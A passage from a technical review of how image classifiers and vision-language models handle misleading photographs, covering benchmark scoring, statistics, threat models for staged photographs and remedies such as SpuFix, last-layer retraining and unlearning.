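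A fixed threshold is quicker. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* accepted a model's answer if at least four of five people agreed with it. The same rule for recognition would accept 92% of the pictures that 90% of people recognise, but also 19% of those that only half recognise. Using more raters would separate the two groups better.

Mayo and colleagues warn that filtering pictures by quick agreement among several annotators tends to remove the hard ones, including those that people would recognise with more time. Instead of discarding every disputed picture, a builder can show them to new raters without a time limit, remove those that most raters still can't name, and publish the votes for the rest. Users can then check whether a model's errors are concentrated on the pictures that raters disagreed about.

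## Scoring models and comparing them over time

A model that mislabels 40% of a set of misleading photographs may be easy to mislead, or it may be a weak model that also mislabels many ordinary photographs. To tell which, a tester needs the model's score on ordinary photographs of the same objects.

### Shared classes and other baselines

ImageNet-A covers 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and ObjectNet shares 113 classes with ImageNet. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models on these and other sets. For each hard set, they cut ImageNet's test set down to the same classes to avoid confusing hard photographs with hard classes. One recent model scores 85.4% on all of ImageNet and 92.6% on ImageNet-A, but these scores aren't a fair comparison of the photographs because ImageNet-A's makers left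 out classes that are easily confused.

Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Perception Encoder* that using only the shared classes rewards a model for knowing ImageNet's classes in particular. Their largest Perception Encoder, a vision-language model from Meta, scored 88.2% on ObjectNet's 113 shared classes and 79.0% on all 313. A rival model, InternVL-C, fell from 80.6% to 67.2%, so the gap between the two grew from 7.6 to 11.8 points. A tester should therefore report both scores and say which labels the model could choose from.

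Models that answer questions about pictures can also get some answers right without the pictures. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested models on MMBench, a multiple-choice test, with the pictures removed. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 90.2% with pictures and 42.0% without them. The most damaging of 133 ways of altering the pictures lowered its score by 30.2 points, which is a third of the full score but 63% of the 48.2 points it gained from having the pictures.

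### Confidence intervals and matched pairs

Suppose that a model labels 20 of 80 photographs of one class correctly, or 25%. The standard error is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 80) ≈ 0.048, or 4.8 percentage points

For a score of 25% on 80 photographs, a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about 15.5% to 34.5%. Another 80 photographs taken in the same way could easily give a score ten points higher or lower, so a ranking of models on one class means little.

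This formula is unreliable when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. If the model gets none of the 80 right, which is common on a filtered set, the formula gives an interval of zero width. Taori and colleagues instead use the Clopper-Pearson method, which finds the true accuracies that are compatible with the result. A model with true accuracy p misses all 80 photographs with probability (1 − p)⁸⁰, which drops below 2.5% once p exceeds 4.5%. The interval for 0 out of 80 is therefore 0% to 4.5%. For 20 out of 80, it is about 16% to 36%.

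Both calculations assume that the photographs are independent, which frames from one video are not.

Matched pairs, such as the same clock with a blank note and with a written one, allow a more precise comparison from few photographs. In an invented example, a photographer photographs 80 objects with and without a misleading cue. The model gets 60 right without the cue and 50 with it, a drop of 12.5 points. If the two sets showed different objects, the interval for the drop would run from about −2 to 27 points, so the cue might have no effect. If the sets showed the same objects and the model's result changed for only 14 of them, 12 from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right, the interval would be about 4 to 21 points. A split at least that uneven would occur only 1.3% of the time if the cue had no effect. Pairing helps because the 66 objects with the same result both times no longer add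 noise.

### Effective robustness

Better models usually do better on everything, including hard photographs. Taori and colleagues plotted the accuracy of 78 standard ImageNet models on ordinary and hard test sets and found that one predicted the other closely. For ObjectNet, the trend explained 95% of the variation. They define effective robustness as the amount by which a model beats this trend:

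effective robustness = accuracy on the hard set − accuracy that the trend predicts from ordinary accuracy

They fitted the trend as a straight line after converting each accuracy to the logarithm of its odds. As an invented example, suppose the odds of a correct answer on the hard set are always one-sixth of those on the ordinary set. A model with 75% ordinary accuracy has odds of 3 to 1, so the trend predicts odds of 1 to 2 on the hard set, or 33% accuracy.

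| Model | Ordinary set | Hard set | Predicted by the trend | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 33% | 33% | 0 |
| B | 90% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| C | 80% | 50% | 40% | +10 points |

Model B scores 27 points higher than A on the hard set, and its accuracy drops less between the two sets (30 points instead of 42). Yet B is no more robust than A in this sense, because any ordinary model with 90% accuracy would do as well. Model C is more robust than B, although B is still the better choice for someone who only wants correct labels.

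A training method can also raise a model's effective robustness by making the model less accurate. Taori and colleagues took classifiers hardened against computed pixel changes and tested them on neighbouring video frames. On one set of videos, the hardened models beat the trend by 6.7 points on average, but the hardened ResNet-50s were 8.5 points less accurate on the hardest frames than a ResNet-50 without the hardening. Testers should therefore report the change in accuracy as well as effective robustness.

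Models weaker than ResNet-50, the model used to filter ImageNet-A's photographs, score close to chance on the set. Above that level, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ordinary photographs comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Rapid progress on a filtered set is therefore partly a result of the filtering.

Effective robustness also depends on which models define the trend. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) and *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) both report that CLIP's robustness drops after further training on ImageNet, and *Spuriosity Rankings* finds this even when only the last layer is trained. This is probably because training on ImageNet gives models an advantage on its ordinary test set, which raises the score the trend predicts for them on the hard one. Models trained on web pictures lack this advantage, so their effective robustness may look somewhat too high.

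### ImageNet-A and ObjectNet since 2019

By 2025, the best vision-language models correctly labelled about nine in ten photographs in both sets. The figures for ResNet-101 come from *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), and those for the newer models come from Bolya and colleagues. ObjectNet scores are for the 113 shared classes.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
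|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, as tested in 2019 | – | 6.1% | 29% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.2% | 4.5% | 36.6% |
| SigLIP, small version | 76.2% | 45.1% | 70.7% |
| CoCa | 86.3% | 90.2% | 82.7% |
| LiT-22B | 85.9% | 90.1% | 87.6% |
| SigLIP2, largest version | 85.0% | 90.5% | 88.0% |
| Perception Encoder, largest version | 85.4% | 92.6% | 88.2% |

The deeper ResNet-152 scored lower on ObjectNet than ResNet-101, which suggests that differences in training or image preprocessing can shift a score by several points. Perception Encoder leads SigLIP2 on ObjectNet by only 0.2 points. With 18,574 photographs, each score has a margin of error of about half a point, so the two models are practically tied.

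Higher accuracy on ImageNet does not explain the whole gain. The small SigLIP model is slightly worse than ResNet-101 on ImageNet but 34 points better on ObjectNet and 41 points better on ImageNet-A. The ResNet family's disadvantage on ImageNet-A accounts for some of the 41-point gap, but not for the gap on ObjectNet.

The best model misses only about 555 of the 7,500 photographs in ImageNet-A, which puts it above the rough human estimate of 90% and leaves little room for improvement. Up to a quarter of these errors could come from the 127 unsuitable photographs that Li and colleagues removed. Models still have room to improve on ObjectNet when all 313 classes count. These scores are from April 2025, and newer models may have passed them.

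### What produced the gains

The results of Bolya and colleagues include several pairs of models that differ mainly in one respect.

| Change | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger SigLIP2 vision encoder (0.3 to 1.1 billion parameters) | +1.9 points | +6.2 points | +3.6 points |
| Larger pictures for EVA 18B (224 to 336 pixels wide) | +0.1 points | +1.6 points | +1.4 points |
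| Further training of Perception Encoder on 22 million captioned videos | +0.2 points | +1.4 points | +1.1 points |

Each change helped more on the hard sets than on ImageNet. Using a model with more parameters helped most, but size alone does not reliably predict scores. With input images of the same width, a medium-sized Perception Encoder slightly outscored EVA 18B on both hard sets, although EVA's vision encoder is more than fifty times as large. The medium-sized model had the advantage of being trained partly to imitate the largest Perception Encoder.

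How developers train a model affects its accuracy even when the data stays the same. Bolya and colleagues changed the training of a CLIP model step by step, keeping the same 2.3 billion captioned pictures and the same amount of computation. Training on heavily cropped, mirrored and brightened or darkened pictures raised accuracy on ObjectNet by 2.4 points. Ending the training with larger pictures raised accuracy on ImageNet by only 0.5 points, but raised the average over six test sets, including both hard ones, by 1.4 points.

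These differences are small compared with the 34 points between ResNet-101 and the small SigLIP model on ObjectNet. SigLIP learned from billions of captioned web pictures, while ResNet-101 learned from about 1.2 million labelled ones. More varied training data is the most likely explanation, although the two models also differ in design and in learning from captions. Among the 204 older models, more varied data was also the only change that made models more robust on several hard test sets. Quantity alone was not enough, since a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million pictures did no better than the trend on ImageNetV2, a later copy of ImageNet's test set. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on as little as a thirty-second of ImageNet, accuracy fell but effective robustness stayed the same.

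A model's score also depends on how the tester asks for the answer. A CLIP-type model compares the picture with class names, which may be ambiguous. *From What to How* (2025) describes errors with names such as "crane", which can be a bird or a machine. More detailed descriptions made CLIP models harder to mislead, especially by written words, though the improvement varied. Correcting the labels also affects scores. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) reports that no model consistently did best on both the original ImageNet labels and a cleaned version. It is unclear how much of the gain since 2019 comes from better wording.

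### An audit of 22 vision-language models

High scores on ImageNet-A don't guarantee that a model can handle other misleading pictures. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (April 2026), Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues audited 22 vision-language models, including versions of CLIP, SigLIP2 and BLIP2. They used ImageNet-A, a set of language-induced adversarial images, and pictures with misleading words, including 1,000 photographs of objects with printed or handwritten labels attached.

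An image generator made the language-induced images from descriptions such as "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day", so they are not photographs. For each of ten animals, Jia and colleagues started with 20 descriptions, then recombined and altered them over eight rounds. They favoured descriptions that still matched the animal but whose pictures a classifier often mislabelled. Over 84% of the final pictures misled the classifier.

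Ordinary CLIP models scored 38.25% on these generated images. Jia and colleagues also tested six CLIP models that had received further training to resist computed pixel changes. These models did worse than ordinary CLIP on photographs, scoring 34.17% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on objects with misleading labels. The further training had apparently made them easier to mislead with such photographs.

This agrees with earlier evidence. The robust ResNet-50 also did poorly on Spurious ImageNet, and hardened ResNets had the lowest effective robustness of the 89 models in *Spuriosity Rankings*. Some hardened models did well on neighbouring video frames, but such frames differ only slightly, and a model can learn to ignore small changes and still rely on a spurious cue.

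SigLIP2 did best overall at naming objects, marking their outlines and answering questions. The result for naming objects is the most relevant to misleading photographs. It is also the easiest to interpret, because Jia and colleagues had to add other components to the vision encoders to test the other two tasks. They used PaliGemma 2 in place of SigLIP2 for answering questions, so PaliGemma 2's language model may account for part of that result. They suggest that SigLIP2's more varied training data explains its lead, but they did not test this.

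### Test photographs in the training data

A high score may also mean that a model has seen the test photographs before. ImageNet-A's photographs came from public websites, often with tags that name the object, so a large training set collected from the web may contain both a photograph and the object's name. The red border on ObjectNet's photographs makes copies of them easier to find, but only for someone who can search the training data.

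*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* tested how much CLIP's accuracy depends on training pictures that closely resemble the test pictures. The researchers removed pictures from a collection of 200 million until the closest matches to each test set were about as distant as those in ImageNet's training set, then trained a small CLIP model on the rest. Accuracy fell most on drawings and other artistic versions of objects, by 11.08% and 5.99% of its previous value. The losses on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet were smaller. Close copies of the test pictures therefore don't explain most of CLIP's success.

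That is good evidence for CLIP models of that size, but weaker for the models at the top of the table. Perception Encoder trained on 5.4 billion captioned pictures, and larger models can memorise more. Nobody outside the company can search its private collection. The best check is to take new photographs by the same method and compare the scores, as ImageNetV2 did for ImageNet's ordinary test set. If a model does much worse on the new photographs and people don't, it has probably learned something specific to the old ones.

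### CounterAnimal and the cues of CLIP models

Even a model that has never seen ImageNet-A may score well on it and still rely on misleading cues. For example, a model trained on web pictures may associate an object with different backgrounds than the ResNet-50s used to filter ImageNet-A did, and the selected photographs may not include those backgrounds.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test set, CounterAnimal, based on cues that CLIP itself relies on. They collected 300 to 800 recent photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, removed unclear ones and sorted the rest by background, such as snow, grass or water. They then ran a CLIP model, ViT-B/32, on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, the photographs with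 the background on which the model was most accurate formed the easy group, and those with the background on which it was least accurate formed the hard group. The finished set has 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs of 45 animals.

The CLIP model recognised 97.62% of polar bears on snow but 70.91% of those on grass. For vultures, accuracy fell from 87.76% against the sky to 41.84% in trees.

| Model | Training data | Easy group | Hard group | Drop |
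|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, used to build the set | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 points |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 points |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's collection | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 points |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp, more strictly filtered | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 points |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 points |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 points |
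| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 points |

Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust to these cues than CLIP models. The 30-point drop is inflated because it was measured on the model used to choose the groups. It is fairer to compare other models that score similarly on the easy group. OpenAI's CLIP and the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 both score about 85% there, but CLIP's score drops five points more. For the DataComp model and ConvNeXt-L, the difference is under two points. The ImageNet models are more robust in both comparisons, but only modestly, and they had the benefit of being trained on exactly these classes.

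Larger CLIP models had smaller drops in accuracy. Among models trained on LAION-2B, the drop shrank from 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 to 10.6 for a much larger model. Training on five times as many pictures of similar quality reduced the drop by less than two points, while stricter filtering helped much more. Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that learning from captions gives CLIP no special protection. If a background nearly always appears with an animal and is the stronger signal, matching pictures with captions teaches the model to use the background too.

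However, the two groups differ in more than background. A vulture against the sky is usually flying with its wings spread, while one in a tree is perched and may be partly hidden by branches. The drop therefore includes the effects of pose and visibility. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) likewise argues that reliance on backgrounds can't be the only cause of the drops in CLIP models.

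Researchers still use CounterAnimal, for example in *SwordBench* (2026), but its photographs have been public since 2024, and newer models may rely on other cues. More training data won't necessarily stop models from relying on such cues. *Stranger Things* (2026) compares three generations of DINO, a family of models that learn from pictures without captions. As training data increased, the gap between the models' scores on objects in typical and unusual surroundings grew from 19.3 to 21.5 and then 23.9 points.

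A tester can repeat the steps used to build CounterAnimal with any newer model. The tester chooses the backgrounds using one half of the photographs and measures the drop in accuracy on the other half, as with ObjectNet's rooms.

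## Judging the security risk and reducing the errors

A classifier can misidentify an ordinary object that happens to be on its side or in an odd place, and someone can also cause this error on purpose. Many remedies help in both cases, but the risk of a deliberate attack also depends on the attacker's goals and abilities.

### What an attacker controls, knows and risks

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that researchers should start from a realistic attacker. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign, for example, could cover the sign or knock it over. By the same reasoning, a staged photograph is a serious threat only where it is easier or safer for the attacker than the alternatives.

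An attacker's control over the photograph varies. A seller trying to get a banned item past a marketplace's image filter chooses the object, the setting, the camera position and which of many shots to upload. Someone trying to mislead a fixed security camera can choose an object and perhaps what is near it, but not the angle or the light. Getting a road sign misclassified is harder still, because a passing car's camera records the sign from many distances and the classifier has to mislabel it from most of them.

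An attacker may not need to know much about the model. Cues such as flags misled several different classifiers, and object poses that misled one model often misled others. Searching for such poses requires only the model's outputs, though a service that only accepts or rejects a picture gives an attacker less information than one that reports its confidence. Most of these results come from older classifiers, and by 2025 the best models recognised about nine in ten of the photographs in ImageNet-A and ObjectNet.

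The cost of a failed attempt matters as much as the success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts with the same object are not independent, so the true chance could be much lower. A service can limit uploads, block accounts after repeated failures or have people check some of the pictures. Human checks are particularly effective because people immediately recognise the object in a good staged photograph. An attacker in front of a guarded camera may be stopped after a single failure.

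The studies of staged photographs describe experiments, and none documents a deliberate attack on a system in use. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a successful attack would look like an ordinary mistake. Estimates of the risk therefore have to rely mainly on experiments.

### Comparison with printed patches and altered signs

The main alternative is to compute a pattern that misleads the model and put it on a real object. *Unadversarial Examples* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) cites demonstrations with glasses frames that made face recognition fail, objects with computed textures that classifiers misread from many angles, and stickers that work almost anywhere on an object. It also cites attacks on systems that detect people and road signs.

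The table compares these methods with staged photographs. Its entries are judgements rather than measurements, because no experiment has tested all three methods on the same objects and models.

| | Staged photograph | Printed patch | Altered road sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Varies widely between objects and models | Can be high on the model it was designed for, less certain on others | Must work from many distances and in changing light |
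| Choice of wrong label | Limited by the available cues and poses, except with written words | Wide, because the designer sets the label | Wide in principle, for the same reason |
| Conspicuousness | Low for a pose or place, higher for a written note | High, because the pattern is visible | Depends on whether the change passes for dirt or graffiti |
| Deniability | High, because it looks like a careless snapshot | Low, because the pattern has no obvious innocent use | Low if someone is caught altering the sign |

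Only some attackers need a specific wrong label. Someone trying to pass as a particular person does, but the seller of a banned item can use any harmless label. In the pose search by Alcorn and colleagues, the best method usually produced the chosen label, but only in renderings and only for labels that the object already tended to receive.

A staged photograph exploits an association that the model learned by accident, such as one that makes a classifier label a picture of a bird feeder "hummingbird". An attacker who can tamper with the training data can plant a similar association deliberately, so that the model gives a chosen label whenever a certain object, called a trigger, is in view. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, searched public datasets for everyday objects that could serve as triggers. They found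 sets of pictures in which a suitable object already appeared with other classes, so changing the labels was enough to create the training examples for the attack. This attack requires access to the training data, which someone who only stages a photograph doesn't have.

### Removing a known cue from the class score

The simplest remedy for a known cue is to stop it from raising the class score. Neuhaus and colleagues do this with SpuFix, which uses their division of the score into components. Once a person has marked some of a class's components as spurious, SpuFix subtracts their positive contributions:

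corrected score = class score − sum of the positive contributions of the spurious components

In the made-up hummingbird example, the component for red petals and glass added 1.4 points. SpuFix would remove those 1.4 points, so the picture of the feeder would get the average score for the class. SpuFix does not change negative contributions, because they represent something other than the cue. It needs no retraining and no new labels for the training pictures.

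To use SpuFix on a second classifier, Neuhaus and colleagues run the class's training pictures through both networks and look for the direction in the second network's features that rises and falls most closely with the spurious component in the first, so nobody has to inspect the second network's features. When a class has several spurious cues, the matched directions may overlap, so SpuFix separates their contributions before subtracting them.

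Neuhaus and colleagues tested the correction on Spurious ImageNet, again using AUC to measure how well a model's confidence separates a class from its cue.

| Model | AUC before | AUC after | Change in ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.630 | 0.763 | −0.6 points |
| ConvNeXt-L, trained on 1,000 classes | 0.803 | 0.819 | None |
| VOLO-D5, trained on 1,000 classes | 0.882 | 0.907 | None |
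| ViT-B, trained first on the full ImageNet | 0.917 | 0.925 | −0.1 points |
| ViT-L (CLIP), trained first on captioned pictures | 0.912 | 0.914 | None |

SpuFix closed 36% of the gap to a perfect AUC of 1 for the robust ResNet-50, 21% for VOLO-D5, and only 2% for the CLIP model. One likely reason for the difference is that the components come from the robust network and only approximately match features in the others.

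Part of the robust network's loss of accuracy is arguably an improvement. In some test pictures of "balance beam" and "puck", cropping had removed the object, so the network had been getting the label right only from the surroundings.

Neuhaus and colleagues recommend SpuFix for any ImageNet model, which is reasonable because it reduces accuracy very little. But it corrects only the 322 cues that people have identified, and the cues in Spurious ImageNet come from that list. Results on that dataset therefore don't show whether SpuFix protects against other cues.

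### Retraining the last layer on balanced data

A classifier that relies on backgrounds may still have learned what the object looks like. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) with Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds pasted onto photographs of water or land. In the usual version, 95% of the training pictures show a bird in its matching habitat.

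They trained a ResNet-50 on versions of the dataset with different shares of matching backgrounds and measured its worst-group accuracy. This is its accuracy on the group of pictures it classifies least accurately.

| Training pictures with a matching background | Test pictures with land or water | Test pictures with a plain grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
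| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

Even the network trained without any images of birds in the wrong habitat recognised the birds well once the background was removed. It had learned useful features of the birds but gave the background too much weight in the final decision.

The remedy, deep feature reweighting, replaces only the last layer, which turns features into class scores. Kirichenko and colleagues train the new layer on a small set of images with equal numbers of each combination of bird and background. The background doesn't predict the label in this set, so using it doesn't help the new layer. They repeat the training on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights. They also penalize the weights to reduce the layer's reliance on unhelpful features.

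In Kirichenko and colleagues' main test, the repair raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. Group DRO, a method that trains the whole network to do well on the worst group, reached 91.4% but required a background label for every training picture. The repair lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%, because they weighted each group by its share of the training data, where the background is usually a helpful clue. An ordinary test would therefore make the repaired classifier look worse, as in the example of cows and camels.

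They also retrained the last layer of an ImageNet classifier on Xiao and colleagues' pictures with random backgrounds. Accuracy improved on these pictures and on objects placed in front of paintings. When they mixed in ordinary pictures, the classifier kept most of its accuracy on those. Training took minutes on one graphics processor.

But, as with ObjectNet, a new last layer can only combine existing features. Kirichenko and colleagues tried to make a ResNet-50 rely more on shape by retraining its last layer on pictures without their original texture. When shape and texture conflicted, the share of decisions based on shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on such pictures raised it to 81.4%. Retraining the last layer also lowered ImageNet accuracy from 76.0% to 65.1%, although mixing in ordinary pictures avoided most of this loss.

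The method also requires knowing the cue, or at least having pictures in which it no longer predicts the label. Photographing every object in every setting can supply these pictures. Photographs used for retraining can't also provide a fair test of the retrained classifier.

### Training on difficult viewpoints

Training the whole network on unusual views might create features that retraining only the last layer can't. Alcorn and colleagues tried training on poses that a classifier had misclassified, but according to Ruan and colleagues, this helped only with the objects used in training.

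Ruan and colleagues designed their own method, Viewpoint-Invariant Adversarial Training (VIAT), to carry over to new objects. It alternates between two steps. The first searches for viewpoints where the current classifier does badly, and the second trains the classifier on pictures from those viewpoints. In the notation of the earlier pose searches, the goal is to find the network weights that minimise

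the sum over all objects of the largest value of (average loss over viewpoints drawn from p + λ × H(p))

Here p is a distribution of viewpoints for one object, and H(p) rewards it for being spread out. The design differs from a fixed collection of bad poses in several ways:

- **More objects.** Ruan used 1,000 digital objects in 100 classes, with nine objects per class for training and one for testing. Alcorn and colleagues had 30 objects in all.
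- **Ranges of viewpoints.** For each object, the search finds up to 15 clusters of bad viewpoints, and the training pictures come from all of them.
- **Repeated searches.** After each round of training, the method updates the viewpoints of one object per class, so the classifier can't simply memorise the old ones.
- **Sharing within a class.** Bad viewpoints are similar for different sofas, for example, so half of the time the method uses viewpoints found for another object of the same class.

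A fast way to reconstruct objects made this practical. Ruan and colleagues report that their search is 160 times as fast as *ViewFool*.

The table shows accuracy on the test objects, which the classifiers had not seen in training, from bad viewpoints found by the new search.

| Training | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet pictures | 9.0% | 29.1% |
| Also typical views of the digital objects | 19.3% | 46.5% |
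| Also random views | 33.5% | 67.3% |
| VIAT, one cluster per object | 58.8% | 82.0% |
| VIAT, several clusters | 59.6% | 83.1% |

Accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed. Random views of the same objects produced nearly half of ResNet-50's gain and about 70% of ViT-B/16's. Searching for bad viewpoints added most of the rest, and using several clusters added only about one point. With only 100 test objects, a difference that small could be due to chance. More varied training objects may therefore explain much of the improvement over the earlier attempt, but nobody has tested each design choice separately against that attempt.

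The gains were much smaller on real photographs. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 35.9% to 37.4% on ObjectNet, from 51.4% to 52.1% on the drone pictures in OOWL500, and from 64.7% to 66.0% on CO3D. Accuracy rose by 8.5 points on MIRO, a set of 120 objects seen from many angles, and by 10.8 points on the renderings in ImageNet-V. In videos of real objects, the gains ranged from 0.5 points for shoes to 5.5 for cameras.

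One reason may be that VIAT learned from renderings, which look different from photographs. Its views also came from the upper half of a sphere around each object, while ObjectNet's workers turned objects on their sides or upside down in cluttered rooms. For now, VIAT is good evidence that a classifier can learn to handle bad views of new digital objects, but not that it can handle them in staged photographs in general.

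### When training against pixel changes makes things worse

Adversarial training usually means training a classifier on pictures with small computed pixel changes so that it resists them. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi show in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that this training can also make the classifier rely more on spurious cues, such as an object's surroundings.

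They explain this with a simple linear model, which predicts a number by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. Some features are core and others merely accompany them. An attacker may change the features by a limited amount ε. In the worst case, the squared error is

(size of the ordinary error + ε × size of the weights)²

The right measure of the weights' size depends on the attacker's limit. In a made-up example, a core feature predicts the answer perfectly with a weight of 1, and a spurious feature normally has the same value as the core feature. The model can use the core feature alone or give each feature a weight of 0.5. The table shows how far the attacker can shift the prediction in each case when ε is 1.

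| Attacker's limit | Core feature only | Both features |
|---|---|---|
| Combined change to all features (ℓ2) | 1 | 0.71 |
| Change to each feature separately (ℓ∞) | 1 | 1 |
| Change to each feature separately, with the spurious feature on three times the scale | 1 | 0.67 |

Under the first limit, the attacker must divide the budget between two features, so using both makes the model harder to mislead. Under the second, the attacker can change both features by the full amount, so the spurious one offers no protection unless its values are larger. If they are three times as large, it helps again, because the model needs only a third of the weight for the same contribution. Real spurious features predict the answer less well than core ones, so relying on them increases the ordinary error. Once ε is large enough, the protection outweighs the increase in error.

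Moayeri and colleagues then tested twenty ImageNet classifiers, all ResNet-18s or ResNet-50s, that had been hardened against pixel changes. Ten were trained with a limit on the combined change across all pixels and ten with a separate limit on each pixel, using five strengths of attack for each kind of limit. On the background swaps by Xiao and colleagues, they compared accuracy on backgrounds from the object's own class with accuracy on random ones. The gap was larger than for ordinary classifiers in nine of the ten models trained with the combined limit and five of the ten trained with the separate limit. For one hardened ResNet-50, random backgrounds caused a relative drop in accuracy of 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary version.

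Results on Waterbirds were similar. The gap between matching and mismatched backgrounds was larger in all ten models trained with the combined limit and in six of the ten trained with the separate limit. These two tests support the theory well for the combined limit but less clearly for the separate one.

A further test, on ObjectNet, gives weaker evidence. Moayeri and colleagues found that hardened models kept a smaller share of their ImageNet accuracy there than ordinary models did. But hardened models are also less accurate on ImageNet, and the trend used to calculate effective robustness predicts that less accurate models keep a smaller share anyway. In the earlier invented example, where the odds of a correct answer were divided by six, a model with 75% ordinary accuracy would keep 44% of it on the hard set, while a model with 60% would keep 33%.

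The finding fits the poor results of hardened CLIP models in the April 2026 audit. Readers can therefore infer little about how a "robust" classifier will handle staged photographs unless they know what kind of change it resists.

### Making objects easier to recognise

Owners can also change the objects instead of the classifier. Salman and colleagues adapted the method for computing misleading patches to make patches that raise the classifier's confidence in the correct label. They placed a patch at random positions, sizes and angles on training pictures of one class, and repeatedly adjusted its colours to reduce the classifier's error.

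They then printed four patches on an ordinary inkjet printer and taped them to household objects. They took phone photographs of each object in 18 poses, with and without the patch, and classified the photographs with a ResNet-18.

| Object | Correct without patch | Correct with patch |
|---|---|---|
| Toy racing car | 22% | 83% |
| Eggnog container | 22% | 44% |
| Coffee pot | 39% | 56% |
| Toy warplane | 67% | 83% |

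Across all four objects, the number of correctly classified photographs rose from 27 to 48 out of 72. The car accounts for more than half of this gain. (A caption gives 27% for the car without a patch, which would mean one more correctly classified photograph.) The coffee pot improved by only three photographs, so the size of the effect for any one object is uncertain.

The patches also helped in conditions that Salman and colleagues had not used to design them. On ImageNet pictures with blur, noise and similar effects, a patch covering 5% of the picture raised accuracy by 31.7 points on average. Computed textures improved recognition of four digital vehicles in simulated fog and snow.

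This remedy suits a warehouse or a landing pad, where one organisation controls both the objects and the camera, but it can't help with a stranger's photograph. It also adds a new cue that is not part of the object. A "racer" patch taped to a coffee pot might make the classifier label the pot "racer", although Salman and colleagues did not test their patches on the wrong objects. Where an attacker could copy or move the patches, the system should also check an object's identity another way.

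### Unlearning in vision-language models

Vision-language models can wrongly report an object because its usual surroundings are in view. Li and colleagues found with ORIC that training the models on harder questions can reduce this error. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead proposes an unlearning method, PURGE, to remove the associations between objects and their surroundings. Unlearning is further training that makes a model less likely to give certain answers while preserving its other abilities.

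PURGE divides pictures into a "retain" set and a "forget" set. One version hides either the background or the object. Another sorts pictures by whether the model answered correctly. The third version, usually the strongest, sorts real pictures by whether they contain the object and a cue. As in SpurLens, a language model suggests the cues and a detector looks for them.

| | Cue present | Cue absent |
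|---|---|---|
| Object present | Used only for testing | Retain the answer "yes" |
| Object absent | Forget the answer "yes" | Used only for testing |

During training, PURGE lowers the probability of "yes" on the forget set and keeps it high on the retain set. Its most effective form applies a larger penalty when the model still gives the unwanted answer as high a probability as it did originally. PURGE trains small additions to the language model and, in two of the three question-answering models tested, the part that connects the language model to the vision encoder. It leaves the vision encoder unchanged.

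In both training sets for the third version, the cue is absent when the answer is "yes" and present when it is "no", so the model could learn a new shortcut, the reverse of its old one. A model that used this reversed rule would get both of the groups kept for testing wrong. Accuracy on the worst of the four groups rose from 32.0% to 60.1% for LLaVA-1.6-7B, from 46.3% to 62.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 47.5% to 59.2% for Qwen3.5-9B, so the models had not fully adopted the reversed rule. But about 60% is a weak result for yes-or-no questions.

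In another test, the object was missing but its usual surroundings remained. The original model wrongly reported the object in 56% to 65% of these pictures, and the three versions of PURGE reduced this to between 12% and 23%. The drop does not seem to come mainly from answering "no" more often to everything, because LLaVA also found more of the objects that were present in POPE, an existing test of object recognition (96.2%, up from 54.5%).

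On MM-SpuBench, a separate test of spurious cues, PURGE corrected 464 of LLaVA's 2,400 answers and made 18 correct ones wrong, raising accuracy from 59.7% to 78.3%. But another table in *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* gives 71.9% for what appears to be the same model and method, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

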